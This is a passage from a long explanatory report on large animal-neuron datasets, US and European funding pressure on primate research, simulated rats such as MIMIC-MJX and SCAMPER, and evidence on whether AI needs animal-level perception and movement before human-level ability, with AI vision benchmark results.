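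| MICrONS (2025) | 1 mouse | 75,000 neurons imaged; 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses mapped | Watched films | MICrONS Explorer |
| OmniMouse (2026) | 73 mice | 2.3 million neurons | Watched films while running | Release promised in April 2026 |
| CalMS21 (2021) | Pairs of mice | 1 million labelled frames, 6 million unlabelled | Fought, mated, investigated | Caltech's data repository |
| MABe competition (2025) | Pairs and groups of mice | Over 400 hours, more than 30 behaviours | Lived together | Kaggle |
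| Rat 7M (2021) | 5 rats | 10.8 hours from six cameras, with 3D markers | Moved freely in an arena | Figshare |
| THINGS ventral stream (2025) | 2 macaques | Responses to 22,248 photographs | Looked at a screen | GIN |
| Neural Latents Benchmark (2021) | 4 macaques | 431 neurons | Reached, timed intervals | DANDI |
| OpenMonkeyPose (2020) | Macaques | 195,228 labelled images | Moved freely in an enclosure | GitHub |

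### A large recording beside a language model's text

Willeke and colleagues report that their collection contains more than 150 billion "neural tokens", each a brightness reading from one neuron. AI developers also measure text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. Meta said in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3 language models on more than 15 trillion. One of the largest collections of single-neuron recordings therefore has about a hundredth as many tokens as Meta used to train language models that are now more than two years old.

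The mouse dataset has many tokens but covers little time. Its 150 billion readings from 2.3 million neurons average about 65,000 per neuron. The microscopes took 6 to 14 readings a second, so that is 1.25 to 3 hours of activity per neuron. Across 323 sessions, the total is roughly 400 to 1,000 hours, equivalent to two to six weeks of one mouse's life. By comparison, LeCun estimated that the text used to train a language model would take 170,000 years to read.

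Recording more neurons adds data, as recording for longer does, but neighbouring neurons often respond in similar ways. Willeke and colleagues found that about 60,000 neurons from eight mice were enough for quite accurate predictions. Larger datasets still brought modest gains, but larger models helped little beyond 80 million parameters, which is very small for a modern AI system. They concluded that models of the brain were limited by a lack of richer recordings, with more varied films and tasks.

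### What the recordings leave out

In most of the large mouse recordings, a metal bar on the skull holds the head still so that the microscope or probe stays in place. The animal can run on a wheel or a floating ball, lick, and move its eyes and whiskers, but it can't turn its head, sniff along a wall, climb or escape. Some laboratories make up for this with virtual reality. Stringer and colleagues, for example, imaged 66,318 neurons while head-fixed mice ran down simulated corridors with different patterns on the walls. But the mouse still feels a wheel underfoot, and its inner ear detects no turning.

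These datasets often record very little behaviour. Willeke and colleagues had recordings from 2.3 million neurons but only five measurements of the mouse's behaviour: its running speed, the position of its pupil in two directions, the size of the pupil and how fast that size was changing. They say they don't know whether their approach would work for more complex behaviour. Zador and colleagues propose scoring artificial animals on most of a species' natural behaviour, and pupil size and running speed are not enough for that. Datasets that cover more natural behaviour, such as Rat 7M, include few neurons or none.

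The datasets also cover few tasks. The brain-wide map spans 279 areas, but the mice performed the same wheel-turning task in all the recordings. A model trained on it could learn a lot about how a mouse decides between left and right, but nothing about how the same brain handles foraging, fighting or raising pups. General intelligence involves switching between such different activities, so the narrow range of tasks is probably the most serious gap for AI.

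Macaque studies usually have two or three animals. If half of all macaques used one strategy for a task and half used another, there would be a one in four chance that two monkeys both used the first, leaving the experimenters with no sign that the second existed. Having only two animals is less of a problem when the aim is to learn how the visual system responds to thousands of photographs, since early vision varies less between monkeys than strategy does. But a model that fits the THINGS recordings has only been shown to fit two monkeys, at the sites where their electrodes were placed.

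Laboratories also differ, even when they try hard to work the same way. For the International Brain Laboratory's *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* (Banga, Benson and colleagues, 2025), ten laboratories aimed a probe at the same point in the brain in the same task and collected 121 repeats. On average, the probe entered the brain 0.36 mm from its target and at an angle 7.5 degrees off. At a depth of 4 mm, that angle alone moves the tip half a millimetre off target, and a mouse's cortex is only about a millimetre thick. No laboratory was reliably worse than the others, so most of the scatter came from the method, probably because skull landmarks do not line up exactly with the brain underneath.

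After the researchers discarded poor recordings by agreed rules, basic measurements such as firing rates were consistent across laboratories. The share of neurons that responded to the picture or to the mouse's choice, a result neuroscientists report very often, sometimes differed between laboratories. Measures that used a neuron's whole pattern of response were more consistent. The finding is fairly encouraging for AI because the researchers could use brain images to check where each probe had gone and label every neuron with its location. Someone pooling recordings from laboratories that don't do this has much less information to work with.

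Banga and colleagues also compared their recordings with the Allen Institute's and another published set. They ran all three through the same spike-sorting software and found similar numbers of neurons per recording site in the same brain regions. Three people rated 100 samples without knowing where each came from and saw no systematic difference in quality. Much of the apparent difference between published datasets may come from the software, which users can rerun, rather than from the animals.

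### Policy and the supply of animals

US policy has turned against animal research since 2025 but has not banned it. That April, the NIH said it would give priority to human-focused research. In July, NIH (2025) said it would no longer issue funding calls limited to animal models, and that some calls might exclude animals altogether. In The Transmitter's *NIH proposal sows concerns over future of animal research, unnecessary costs*, the neurologist Arnold Kriegstein said that phasing out animals now would be a "disaster" for neuroscience, much of which depends on mice and monkeys. Others feared they would have to add a token non-animal experiment to every application.

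NIH then softened the message, clarifying that scientists could still propose work on laboratory animals alone if they showed that it was necessary and that no other method would do. But the agency has also promised to publish its spending each year to show that money for animal studies is falling.

The NIH counts computer models and AI among the alternatives to animal experiments it wants to encourage. A model like that of Willeke and colleagues could replace some experiments, because researchers can use it to predict how a mouse's neurons would respond to a new film. But they needed 73 mice to train it, and they think better models will need more recordings. If funding for animal experiments shrinks quickly, there will be less data to build these models.

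Neuroscience funding is also reaching fewer laboratories. The Transmitter found that the NIH awarded 37% fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025 than in past years, although it spent nearly its whole budget. The large mouse projects are partly protected because they have other funders. Willeke and colleagues, for example, received money from a private donor, the National Science Foundation and IARPA.

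Monkey research is more exposed to funding and political pressure. The NIH funds seven national primate centres, which breed monkeys, run their own studies and supply animals to other laboratories. The centres have faced flat funding and rising political pressure while China builds up its own facilities, according to The Transmitter's *U.S. national primate research centers face an uncertain future* (2026). In December 2025, twenty congressional offices asked the NIH to end its support for the centres within three to five years (Cobb, 2026, *FASEB Takes Action to Support National Primate Research Centers*). By July 2026, four of the seven had dropped "primate" from their names (The Transmitter, *Two primate centers drop ‘primate’ from their name*).

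The Oregon centre, which receives the largest base grant of the seven ($13.7 million), has come closest to closing. In February 2026 its host, Oregon Health & Science University, voted to negotiate with the NIH about turning it into a sanctuary. The same month, the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, told Politico that he was working to convert at least one centre, according to OPB's *OHSU’s leadership proposes a compromise for the primate research center* (2026). The Transmitter's *Oregon primate center scientists fight proposed sanctuary transition* describes the campaign against the Oregon proposal. There turned out to be no federal money for a sanctuary.

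On 27 July the university's board voted unanimously for something in between. The university will shrink the colony, stop selling monkeys to other institutions, keep only research that no other centre can do, and move towards methods without animals. The colony has about 4,500 monkeys, roughly 5% of all the research primates in the country (Templeton, 2026, *OHSU board greenlights plan for fewer monkeys in research, investments in alternatives*). In its resolution (OHSU, 2026), the board anticipates that the centre will lose its status as a national primate centre and asks for a date by which the university will stop subsidising primate research, but it sets no target for the size of the colony. The university's president told staff that little would probably change for a couple of years (The Transmitter, *Oregon primate research center to downsize monkey colony, pivot to non-animal models*).

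Monkeys were already scarce. A 2023 National Academies report found that 64% of the NIH-supported researchers it surveyed had trouble getting the primates they needed, and that in 2021 the national centres could not meet two-thirds of requests for animals never used in a study (summarised in Fortune's *Solving ‘the next public health crisis’ is being undermined by a shortage*, 2023). Oregon sold 120 monkeys to outside researchers in its 2024–25 grant year. At two or three animals per study, that would be enough for 40 to 60 studies of the kind AI researchers use, although many of the monkeys were presumably used in vaccine and disease research.

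Primate research may not be secure in Europe either. The Dutch Senate has ordered the Biomedical Primate Research Centre, a major European facility, to move its funding away from primate experiments by 2030. The THINGS recordings, a leading dataset from two monkeys, came from a different Dutch institute, but they show how much one country's laboratories can matter.

In *Without monkeys, neuroscience has no future* (The Transmitter, 2025), Cory Miller, Anthony Movshon and Doris Tsao, who all work with monkeys, argue that primate research was essential to brain-computer interfaces and artificial neural networks, and that cuts to it put further progress in both at risk. They are right about the interfaces, which surgeons could hardly have tried in people without years of work on monkeys. Their claim about neural networks is weaker, because the main designs owe little to monkeys.

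Existing datasets won't disappear, and public archives let researchers use a recording made in 2021 to test a model built in 2026. New macaque recordings will probably become rarer, more expensive and more concentrated in a few places, some of them in China, where American and European researchers may find it harder to get the data. Mouse recordings should keep growing, because breeders can supply mice easily and private money can pay for the equipment. That would tilt the evidence available to AI further towards mice, which are the easiest of these animals to record and the least like people.

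## Artificial rats: how they are built and how close they come

The virtual rodent, a physically simulated rat body controlled by an artificial neural network, is the most developed attempt so far at an artificial laboratory mammal. Researchers can use film of freely moving rats to train it to move. A team from Harvard and Google DeepMind built the first version in 2019, and by October 2026 its successors could walk, trot, gallop, rear and search for food. Bence Ölveczky, the rat researcher who co-signed the 2023 NeuroAI article, has worked on every version.

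### Learning from rewards alone

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, built the rat's body in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. According to *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze*, a later study that used the same body, it has 67 bones whose sizes are averages from seven rats. Its joints are moved by 38 motors, and in the spine, neck and tail a single motor bends several joints at once, as a tendon would. A camera on the head gives the network a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. The network also receives signals from the body, such as the angle of each joint, the position of the paws and which way is up.

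Merel and colleagues trained a single network by reinforcement learning to control a virtual rodent in four tasks. The rodent had to run along a corridor and jump over gaps, collect blue balls in a maze, and climb out of a bowl of hilly ground. It also had to tap a ball with a forepaw and tap it again 0.8 seconds later, to within 0.1 seconds, a task adapted from one that Ölveczky's laboratory gave to real rats. The network had to identify the task from the camera image alone. Climbing out of the bowl was the hardest to learn alongside the others, so the researchers trained a separate network on it and nudged the main one towards copying it.

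The network learned all four tasks, and the virtual rodent ran, reared, jumped and spun. But the rewards depended only on results, so an odd movement that reached the ball earned as much as a rat-like one, and many of the movements looked unlike those of real rats. When the virtual rodent galloped, though, it took as many strides per second as a real rat without being trained to, which suggests that the size and weight of the body determine part of how a rat moves.

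The researchers then studied the network as neuroscientists study a brain. Activity changed over 1 to 10 seconds in the part that processed sensory input and predicted reward, and in less than a second in the part that produced movement. When they silenced 64 units in the last layer of the movement part, the rodent could no longer perform a spinning jump properly. When they silenced units in the other part, it still jumped but sometimes missed the ball. These results matched what the researchers knew of the network's design, so they were a useful check on the methods of neuroscience. The researchers could learn little about rats from them, because they had no rat recordings to compare with the network.

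### Imitating real rats

In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues rewarded the virtual rodent for moving like particular rats rather than for finishing tasks. They filmed each rat with several cameras and used the DANNCE tracker to locate 23 points on its body 50 times a second. The network received the upcoming poses from the recording and had to produce the forces that would move the simulated body into them.

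Engineers call this problem inverse dynamics, which means working out the forces that will produce a desired movement. Forward dynamics means working out the movement that results from given forces. Reaching for a cup of coffee involves inverse dynamics, because the brain plans the path of the arm and then turns it into commands to the muscles (Harvard Gazette, 2024).

The same movement can require very different forces depending on the limb's position. Suppose a limb 2 cm long and weighing 10 grams starts swinging upwards from the joint at one end, with an angular acceleration of 100 radians per second squared. If the limb hangs straight down, gravity has no turning effect at first, and the joint needs a torque (turning force) of about 0.13 millinewton-metres. If the limb is horizontal, the joint also has to hold up its weight, which takes another 0.98 millinewton-metres, so the same acceleration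 needs about eight times the torque. A researcher therefore could not easily predict the activity of a brain area that computes torques from the limb's speed or angle alone.

Aldarondo and colleagues compared the network with neurons in the rat's motor cortex and the part of the striatum that deals with movement. The network's internal activity predicted the neurons' activity better than any feature of the rat's movements did, and the researchers concluded that the activity in both regions is consistent with inverse dynamics. According to the review *Embodied sensorimotor control*, the network also outperformed the other kinds of model the researchers tried.

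In an August 2025 *Author Correction*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues explained that the last step of their software had deleted short stretches of spikes at regular intervals in some cells. Their quality checks had then rejected those cells, although the software had tracked them well. The corrected analysis includes 2,654 probable single neurons from the striatum and 1,177 from the motor cortex, up from 1,249 and 843. The conclusions did not change, and the effects were about as large as before.

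This is the strongest evidence so far that an artificial animal can resemble a real one in its internal activity as well as its movement. The researchers trained the network only to move like a rat, and its activity came to resemble the brain's as a result. However, the network's activity mixes the planned movement with the current state of the body, so it could predict any neuron that carries such a mixture, whatever the neuron does with it. In 2015 Risa Kawai, Ölveczky and colleagues found that rats that had already learned a timed movement could still perform it after losing their motor cortex. The motor cortex may therefore carry signals about forces without being the area that moves the limbs.

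The network's design includes some randomness, and the amount in each kind of behaviour also predicted how variable the rats' neurons were. This variability made the network more robust, in a way that fits the minimal intervention principle from control theory, which says that a good controller corrects only the errors that affect its goal. For example, someone carrying a full cup has to keep it level but can let their elbow drift.

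### From a computing cluster to one graphics processor

The 2024 system needed large computing clusters, and the team had not released all of its software. *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt it as free software that runs thousands of simulated bodies at once on a single graphics processor. One program converts points tracked on the animal's surface into joint angles, and can process an hour of film in about ten minutes. Another trains the controller by rewarding it for matching those angles and the positions of the body and paws, and penalising wasted effort.

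The simulated rat usually stayed within about 7 mm of the recorded one, less than 5% of the animal's length. Zhang and colleagues trained it on five-second clips, then tested it on whole three-hour sessions, restarting it whenever it strayed too far. About 83% of the runs lasted at least two minutes. Most of the improvement came from the first 50 clips, about four minutes of behaviour, and by 100 clips the controller did almost as well on new clips as on its training clips. These results cover a narrow range of behaviour, mostly walking, rearing and grooming.

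A controller that only copies recordings cannot do anything new. To reuse it, the researchers split it into an encoder, which compresses the next few poses into a short code they call a "motor intention", and a decoder, which turns the code and the state of the body into forces. For a new task, they keep the decoder fixed and train a new network to send it codes. Artificial rats that used this method could escape from the bowl of hilly ground, which a network trained from scratch could not, and their footfalls were much like those of real rats. But they could not run faster than about 0.6 metres per second, because the filmed rats rarely did. A network trained from scratch reached 2 metres per second, though its gait was jittery and unnatural.

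Zhang and colleagues applied the same software to a fruit fly, a stick insect, a worm and a mouse's arm. Zador and colleagues hope that a system that reproduces one species will be easy to adapt to others. The software did adapt easily, although each animal still needed its own film and a detailed model of its body. But the controllers have to be trained from the beginning for each new species, and the study did not test whether training with one animal's body shortens training with another's.

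### SCAMPER's four training stages

The MIMIC-MJX rat moved well but explored badly. A real rat in an unfamiliar arena wanders, stops, rears and sets off again, and so comes across food. A virtual rodent that does not wander may never earn a first reward and then has nothing to learn from. SCAMPER, a system described in *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) by researchers at Google, Harvard, the Salk Institute and institutions in Montreal, addresses this problem. They train it in four stages:

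1. They train an expert network by reinforcement learning to reproduce the recorded clips. The expert receives the state of the body and the next five target poses, and sets the torques for the 38 motors 100 times a second.
2. They train three more networks together to do the same job using a much smaller code. An encoder compresses the body's state and the target poses into 16 numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers and the body's state into torques. The third network, called the motion prior, learns to guess the 16 numbers from the body's state alone, without the target poses.
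3. They freeze these networks and train another one, the behaviour prior, to make the same guess.
4. For each new task, they drop the encoder, since there is no recording to follow, and train a new network by reinforcement learning to steer the frozen parts.

The new network in stage 4 produces a correction and a signal that works as a switch. With the switch in one position, SCAMPER uses the motion prior and moves with a purpose:

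code = motion prior's guess + correction

In the other position, it uses the behaviour prior and explores:

code = behaviour prior's guess + random noise

Either way, the decoder turns the resulting code into movement. The switch turns on when the signal rises above 0.7 and turns off when it falls below 0.3, so small changes in the signal do not make it flicker.

### Why the rat needs two priors

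Both priors take the same input and make the same kind of guess, but they learn different things because the researchers train them differently. In the film, rats that were standing still sometimes stayed still, sometimes groomed and sometimes reared. The motion prior mostly learns to continue the current behaviour, whereas the behaviour prior also learns how often rats switch to another.

The researchers explain this with a short piece of mathematics. They measure the gap between the encoder and a prior with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. On average, the gap is the sum of two quantities:

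average gap = I + D

I is the information the code carries about the target movement beyond what the body's state already reveals. D is the gap between the prior and the encoder's average output for that state across all the movements that could follow.

In stage 2 the encoder and the motion prior train together, so training can reduce the gap by lowering I, which makes the code less informative about where the movement is heading. This harms imitation, so the researchers have to keep the pressure to close the gap weak, and the motion prior never gets very close to the encoder. In stage 3 the encoder is frozen, which fixes I, so the behaviour prior can reduce the gap only by lowering D. To do that, it has to learn the changes from one behaviour to another. The final gap was 14.35 units for the motion prior and 5.88 for the behaviour prior.

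The researchers compared the priors by letting each one drive the virtual rodent at random in 842 five-second runs. With a little noise, the behaviour prior produced about as much variety as the film of real rats, and with more noise it produced more. Under the motion prior, the rodent tended to continue whatever it was doing. The researchers also compared how much time the simulated and real rats spent at each body height, using a measure on which 0 is a perfect match. At one low noise setting, the behaviour prior scored 0.0045 and the motion prior 0.0115.

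However, the behaviour prior was harder to steer. When the researchers trained the virtual rodent on the running task with corrections to the behaviour prior instead of the motion prior, it never learned to gallop.

### Gait, rearing and foraging

In the running task, the virtual rodent earned a reward for keeping to a set speed. The researchers compared its steps with published measurements of healthy rats on 18 features, such as how long each paw stays on the ground. They scored each feature by dividing the difference between the simulated and real averages by the spread (standard deviation) among real strides. A score of 1 means that the simulated average is as far from the real average as a typical real stride is.

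| Gait | SCAMPER | MIMIC-MJX | Network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.59 | 1.28 | 3.44 |
| Trot | 1.19 | 2.72 | 11.01 |
| Gallop | 1.91 | 2.74 | 5.91 |

SCAMPER's walk is hard to distinguish from a rat's by this measure, although real walking strides vary a lot, which makes a low score easier to get. Its gallop is clearly different. A real galloping rat keeps its left front paw on the ground for about 40% of each stride, and the simulated one for only 18%, a difference of almost seven standard deviations. Still, the virtual rodent trotted and galloped even though the film contained no sustained or fast running. MIMIC-MJX could not match speeds above 0.5 metres per second in this comparison, so it never trotted or galloped.

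In the rearing task, the virtual rodent had to walk a metre, raise its head to 20 cm, the greatest height any rat in the film had reached, and hold it there for one second. The head could be off by no more than 1 cm sideways and 2 cm in height. SCAMPER eventually succeeded in most attempts. MIMIC-MJX reached the height but rarely held it for long enough, and the network trained from scratch never reached it.

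The foraging task showed when exploration was needed. The virtual rodent started in the centre of a round arena 4 metres across and had 20 seconds to find ten treats. Each treat gave off a simulated scent that faded within a fraction of a metre. When the treats were close to the centre, every system found some. When the researchers placed them all at least 1.5 metres away, the rodent could smell nothing at the start, and only the full version of SCAMPER solved the task. Early in training it wandered, relying mostly on the behaviour prior. Later it went from treat to treat, relying mostly on the motion prior.

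The researchers also tested whether the switch was necessary by replacing it with a fixed timetable that changed from exploring to purposeful movement during training. The rodent collected 9.94 treats on average if the change was complete by 30% of the way through training, and none if the change came later. Blending the two priors in fixed proportions worked about as well with a quarter of the weight on the motion prior (9.91 treats) and failed completely with half or more. Success therefore depended on a suitable mixture of exploration and control, and the learned switch saved the researchers from having to find it by hand.

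### What the virtual rodent lacks

SCAMPER learned from about an hour of film, made up of 842 clips of rats walking, rearing, grooming or sitting still in an empty arena. None of the rats dug, climbed, fought, ate or carried anything, which the researchers call the most important limitation.

SCAMPER also cannot see or hear. It senses its own body and receives a number for the strength of a scent and the direction in which the scent increases. The 2019 rodent had a camera, but its vision was very unlike a rat's, and neither version has whiskers, which rats use constantly to feel their way. The simulations also don't model touch realistically. To save computing time, Zhang and colleagues calculated only the contacts between the ground and the paws or head, so when their rat grooms itself, its paws can pass through its face.

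Training took more practice than any rat could get. The first three stages used six billion steps of a hundredth of a second each, almost two years of simulated movement, to learn from one hour of film. Each run of the foraging task added another seven and a half months. The first three stages took only about 56 hours on a graphics processor, which is little computing time for a laboratory.

### Muscles

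The virtual rodent's motors apply torques directly to its joints, whereas an animal's muscles can only pull. Most joints have muscles on opposite sides, and if both pull harder, the limb becomes stiffer but does not move, as when a person tenses an arm while holding it still. Researchers therefore cannot tell from film exactly what the muscles did. A controller could copy an animal's movement perfectly while using muscles quite differently from the animal.

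Leonardis, Thanawalla and colleagues (2025), in *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics*, studied this in a simulated mouse arm with nine muscles, three directions of movement at the shoulder and one at the elbow. They used 46 reaches for a drop of water by one mouse, less than 14 seconds of movement in total, and recordings of the electrical activity in its biceps and triceps. A controller rewarded only for matching the joint angles followed the real arm to within a millimetre, but drove the biceps much harder than the mouse did. When they added a penalty for strong commands, the simulated biceps activity came closer to the mouse's, while the triceps activity hardly changed. Movement tended to become less accurate as the muscle activity became more realistic. One mouse is a very small sample, but the experiment shows that copying an animal's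 movement is not enough to recover how it controls its muscles.

Whole-body mouse models also exist. *Embodied sensorimotor control* describes how researchers used one with muscles in its upper limbs to study how neurons in the cortex represent errors while an animal adapts a movement. The obvious next step would be a whole-body rodent with muscles throughout and a controller that can walk, rear and explore, but building one is slow because someone has to find where each muscle attaches and estimate how hard it can pull.

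### Monkeys, flies and fish

There seems to be no monkey equivalent of the virtual rodent. *Embodied sensorimotor control* mentions a relatively early skeletal model of a whole macaque, but models of monkey movement, like the experiments, have focused mostly on the arm. Imitation training needs continuous three-dimensional recordings of movement, which public collections of macaque poses mostly lack. A monkey's hands make the problem harder, because the controller would have to handle many small joints and their contact with objects.

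Work on smaller animals is further ahead in some respects. The fruit fly model in MIMIC-MJX has so many joints that it has 102 ways to move, compared with the rat's 74. It came close to its best performance after about 120 million training steps, compared with 650 million for the rat, although the fly only had to walk. Biologists have also mapped the wiring of the whole nervous system in the laboratory worm and the fruit fly, so researchers can base a simulated animal's controller on a real wiring diagram, which nobody can yet do for a rat. In 2025 Reece Keller and colleagues trained a simulated zebrafish with an internal drive that made it change behaviour without any outside reward. The simulations are therefore more complete for the smaller animals, which come early in the series of tests that Zador and colleagues proposed.

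### Distance from the embodied Turing test

The SCAMPER and MIMIC-MJX teams did not have judges assess their simulated animals, as the embodied Turing test requires. If judges had seen only short clips of walking, the simulated rat might well have passed, because its walk differs from the average real stride by less than individual real strides do. It would have been less likely to pass in clips of galloping.

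The tests of SCAMPER's spontaneous behaviour lasted five seconds each, and longer observation would quickly distinguish the virtual rodent from a real rat. Over an hour, a real rat eats, sleeps, gnaws, sniffs other rats and hides from a shadow overhead, none of which the virtual rodent can do. A real rat's behaviour also depends on whether it is hungry, tired or frightened. The behaviour prior responds only to the current state of the virtual body, and SCAMPER's only counterpart to drives such as hunger is the reward that its makers choose for each task.

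The virtual rodent has come a long way on the part of the test that covers moving over flat ground, but it has barely started on handling objects, social life and choosing what to do. Progress on movement has been fast, from odd jumps in 2019 to a convincing walk in 2026. It will probably slow unless researchers record rats in richer environments, because each version has been able to do little that differed much from the recordings it was built from.

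### What robotics and AI have gained

So far, most ideas have moved from robotics and computer graphics into the virtual rodent. In 2018, graphics researchers had already trained simulated human characters to imitate recorded movements. SCAMPER builds on PULSE, a system for simulated humanoids, and MIMIC-MJX fits a skeleton to tracked points with a method from robotics. The MIMIC-MJX and SCAMPER teams present their systems as tools for studying animals and tested them only in simulation.

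SCAMPER's behaviour prior is the most likely contribution from artificial rats to humanoid control. It solves a problem that PULSE also has: a simulated body left to itself tends to settle into one kind of movement. Engineers could add the same component to a humanoid controller, and a robot that explores in sensible ways could learn from rarer rewards. But nothing in the method depends on rats, and film of people would work as well for training a humanoid. At least one member of the 2024 team has since moved to Fauna Robotics, a company in New York, so some of the team's experience may reach robotics that way.

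The virtual rodent has not yet contributed anything to general intelligence in AI. It solves tasks that are simple by the standards of current AI, such as walking at a set speed and collecting treats, and each new task requires months of simulated practice. Its value so far is to neuroscience, because researchers can inspect, silence or retrain every unit of the network that controls the simulated body and compare the network's activity with recordings from real rats. SCAMPER now lets them make that comparison while the animal and the model learn the same task, though the SCAMPER study included no neural recordings.

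## Whether human-level ability requires animal-level ability first

People who say that AI must match animals first may mean that a machine needs an animal's skill at seeing and moving before it can reason well, before it can act in the physical world, or before it can be generally intelligent. Results from 2026 count strongly against the claim about reasoning. The evidence on physical action is mixed, and the evidence on general intelligence is only indirect.

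### Mathematics without a body

Some AI models have learned advanced mathematics without first learning to walk, handle objects or look for food. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and the proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites both results as examples of how far the best models have advanced. Language-model agents now also finish long software tasks that require planning and recovering from mistakes as well as knowledge.

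The evidence is close to decisive that human-level reasoning does not require animal-level ability first. Developers who started from human language, against the advice of Zador and colleagues, now have systems that can prove a theorem mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years.

A defender of the animal-first view could reply that the models relied on human physical experience. They learned from text by people who had spent their lives seeing and moving, and Alpöge guided Claude for much of the work. This may well be true, and it would preserve Moravec's idea that abstract thought rests on older knowledge of the physical world. But engineers who can get that knowledge from text don't need to build an artificial rat for it.

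Another reply is that Moravec would have expected this, since a machine that proves the Riemann hypothesis before it can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen fits his paradox. The proofs refute the claim that animal skills have to come first, but not the claim that they account for most of the difficulty. Zador and colleagues made both claims, and the second could still be right.

### Questions that people find easy

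Something like Moravec's paradox also appears within language models, which are better at working with symbols than at seeing. For their exam, Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that people should find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The exam includes a group only if at least one of five leading models answered its original question wrong in May or June 2026 and at least three out of four people answered it correctly.

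In November, Kelly and colleagues reported results for 18 models. They gave each model several tries at every question and calculated how often it would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries | All 16, maths and symbol questions | All 16, vision questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
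| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |

If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would answer 16 questions in a row correctly with probability 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The top five models averaged 86%, so their mistakes cluster on particular questions.

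Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). A language model sorted the errors by cause, and a second model agreed with it on 84% of them, so these shares are approximate.

Reasoning for longer hardly improved a model's vision. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, its score for 16 right answers rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbol questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Thinking harder doesn't help a model that has misread a picture. This is fairly good evidence that perception is a separate ability that reasoning can't replace, as Moravec thought.

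The exam is much weaker evidence that models see worse than people. The people who tested it answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, while the top five models got 96% to 98% on a single try at the whole set. Kelly and colleagues had also removed the questions that people found hardest, which favours the people. They didn't ask anyone the same question repeatedly, so there is no human score for 16 correct answers in a row. *HumanVQA* (November 2026), a study of questions about pictures, has a similar result. Gemini 3.8 Flash, only 13th of the 18 models in the Google exam, missed 28 questions that people got right, but every model in the study got at least 32 questions right that people missed.

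People and models are weakest in different areas. On the full set of candidate questions, people were least accurate on maths and symbols (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%), whereas the models' accuracy ranged from 98% on maths and symbols down to 83% on vision. The two groups answered different sets of questions, so only the order of the areas can be compared, not the scores.

Some of the vision questions, such as those about charts, neon signs or drawn arrows, have little to do with what animals do. Judging where things are is closer to what an animal needs, and one kind of failure suggests an advantage of having a body. In 16% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the mistake involved a partly hidden object. A monkey that can't see all of an object can move its head or pick the object up, but a model answering a question about a photograph has only one view.

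The weakness is also shrinking without help from artificial animals. The score on vision questions doubled between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and rose from 73.9% to 90.2% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Cars and household robots

Acting in the physical world takes some skill at sensing and moving, so the animal-first claim is true but nearly trivial if it means only that. The more interesting versions are that engineers must match a rat before they can match a person, or that they must study animals to build that skill.

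Driving is the best evidence against the claim that human-level ability requires animal-level ability first. Driverless taxis have proved more flexible than Zador and colleagues' account of self-driving cars suggested, and their developers got there without first building an artificial animal. But a car is an easy body to control. It has a steering wheel, an accelerator and a brake, and it mostly travels on surfaces that people built for it, under written rules.

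Above all, a self-driving car has to avoid touching things, whereas a household robot has to handle them all day and judge how heavy, slippery or fragile they are, in rooms that nobody arranged for it. The Transmitter's essay on agency gave cleaning a house as an example of a task that nobody yet knew how to make an autonomous system do.

Some robots that use language models are built from separate modules, an approach the essay questioned. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) describes work from 2022 and 2023 in which a language model wrote a high-level plan and a robot carried it out. These systems needed a lot of extra training, and cost, safety and slow development held the work back.

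Joining a slow planner to a fast controller isn't obviously a mistake, since animals have something similar. *NeuroAI and Beyond* describes the motor system as layered, from the spinal cord, which responds within milliseconds, to the cortex, which plans far ahead. It suggests that robots would be more flexible and robust if they were built this way. Designers can do this without first building a machine that behaves like a rat.

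### The Animal-AI Environment

Some researchers have given AI the same kinds of tasks that psychologists give to animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known set. The environment, which first appeared in 2019, is a simulated laboratory that looks like a simple video game. An agent moves around a square arena 40 times its own width. Green and yellow balls stand for food, and red balls and red patches of floor are harmful. The agent's score falls steadily, which imitates the hunger that makes a laboratory animal hurry.

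The environment comes with 900 tests in ten levels. Each level has 30 tasks, and each task has three versions.

| Level | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach food in an open arena |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the better reward, for example in a Y-shaped maze |
| 3. Static obstacles | Find food behind walls and other objects |
| 4. Avoidance | Reach food without touching anything harmful |
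| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Work out where food must be, or get it down from a support |
| 6. Generalisation | Do similar tasks with different colours |
| 7. Internal modelling | Do similar tasks while the lights go out for a time |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | Keep track of food that has gone out of sight |
| 9. Numerosity and advanced preferences | Pick the option with the most food |
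| 10. Causal reasoning | Move blocks to get at food |

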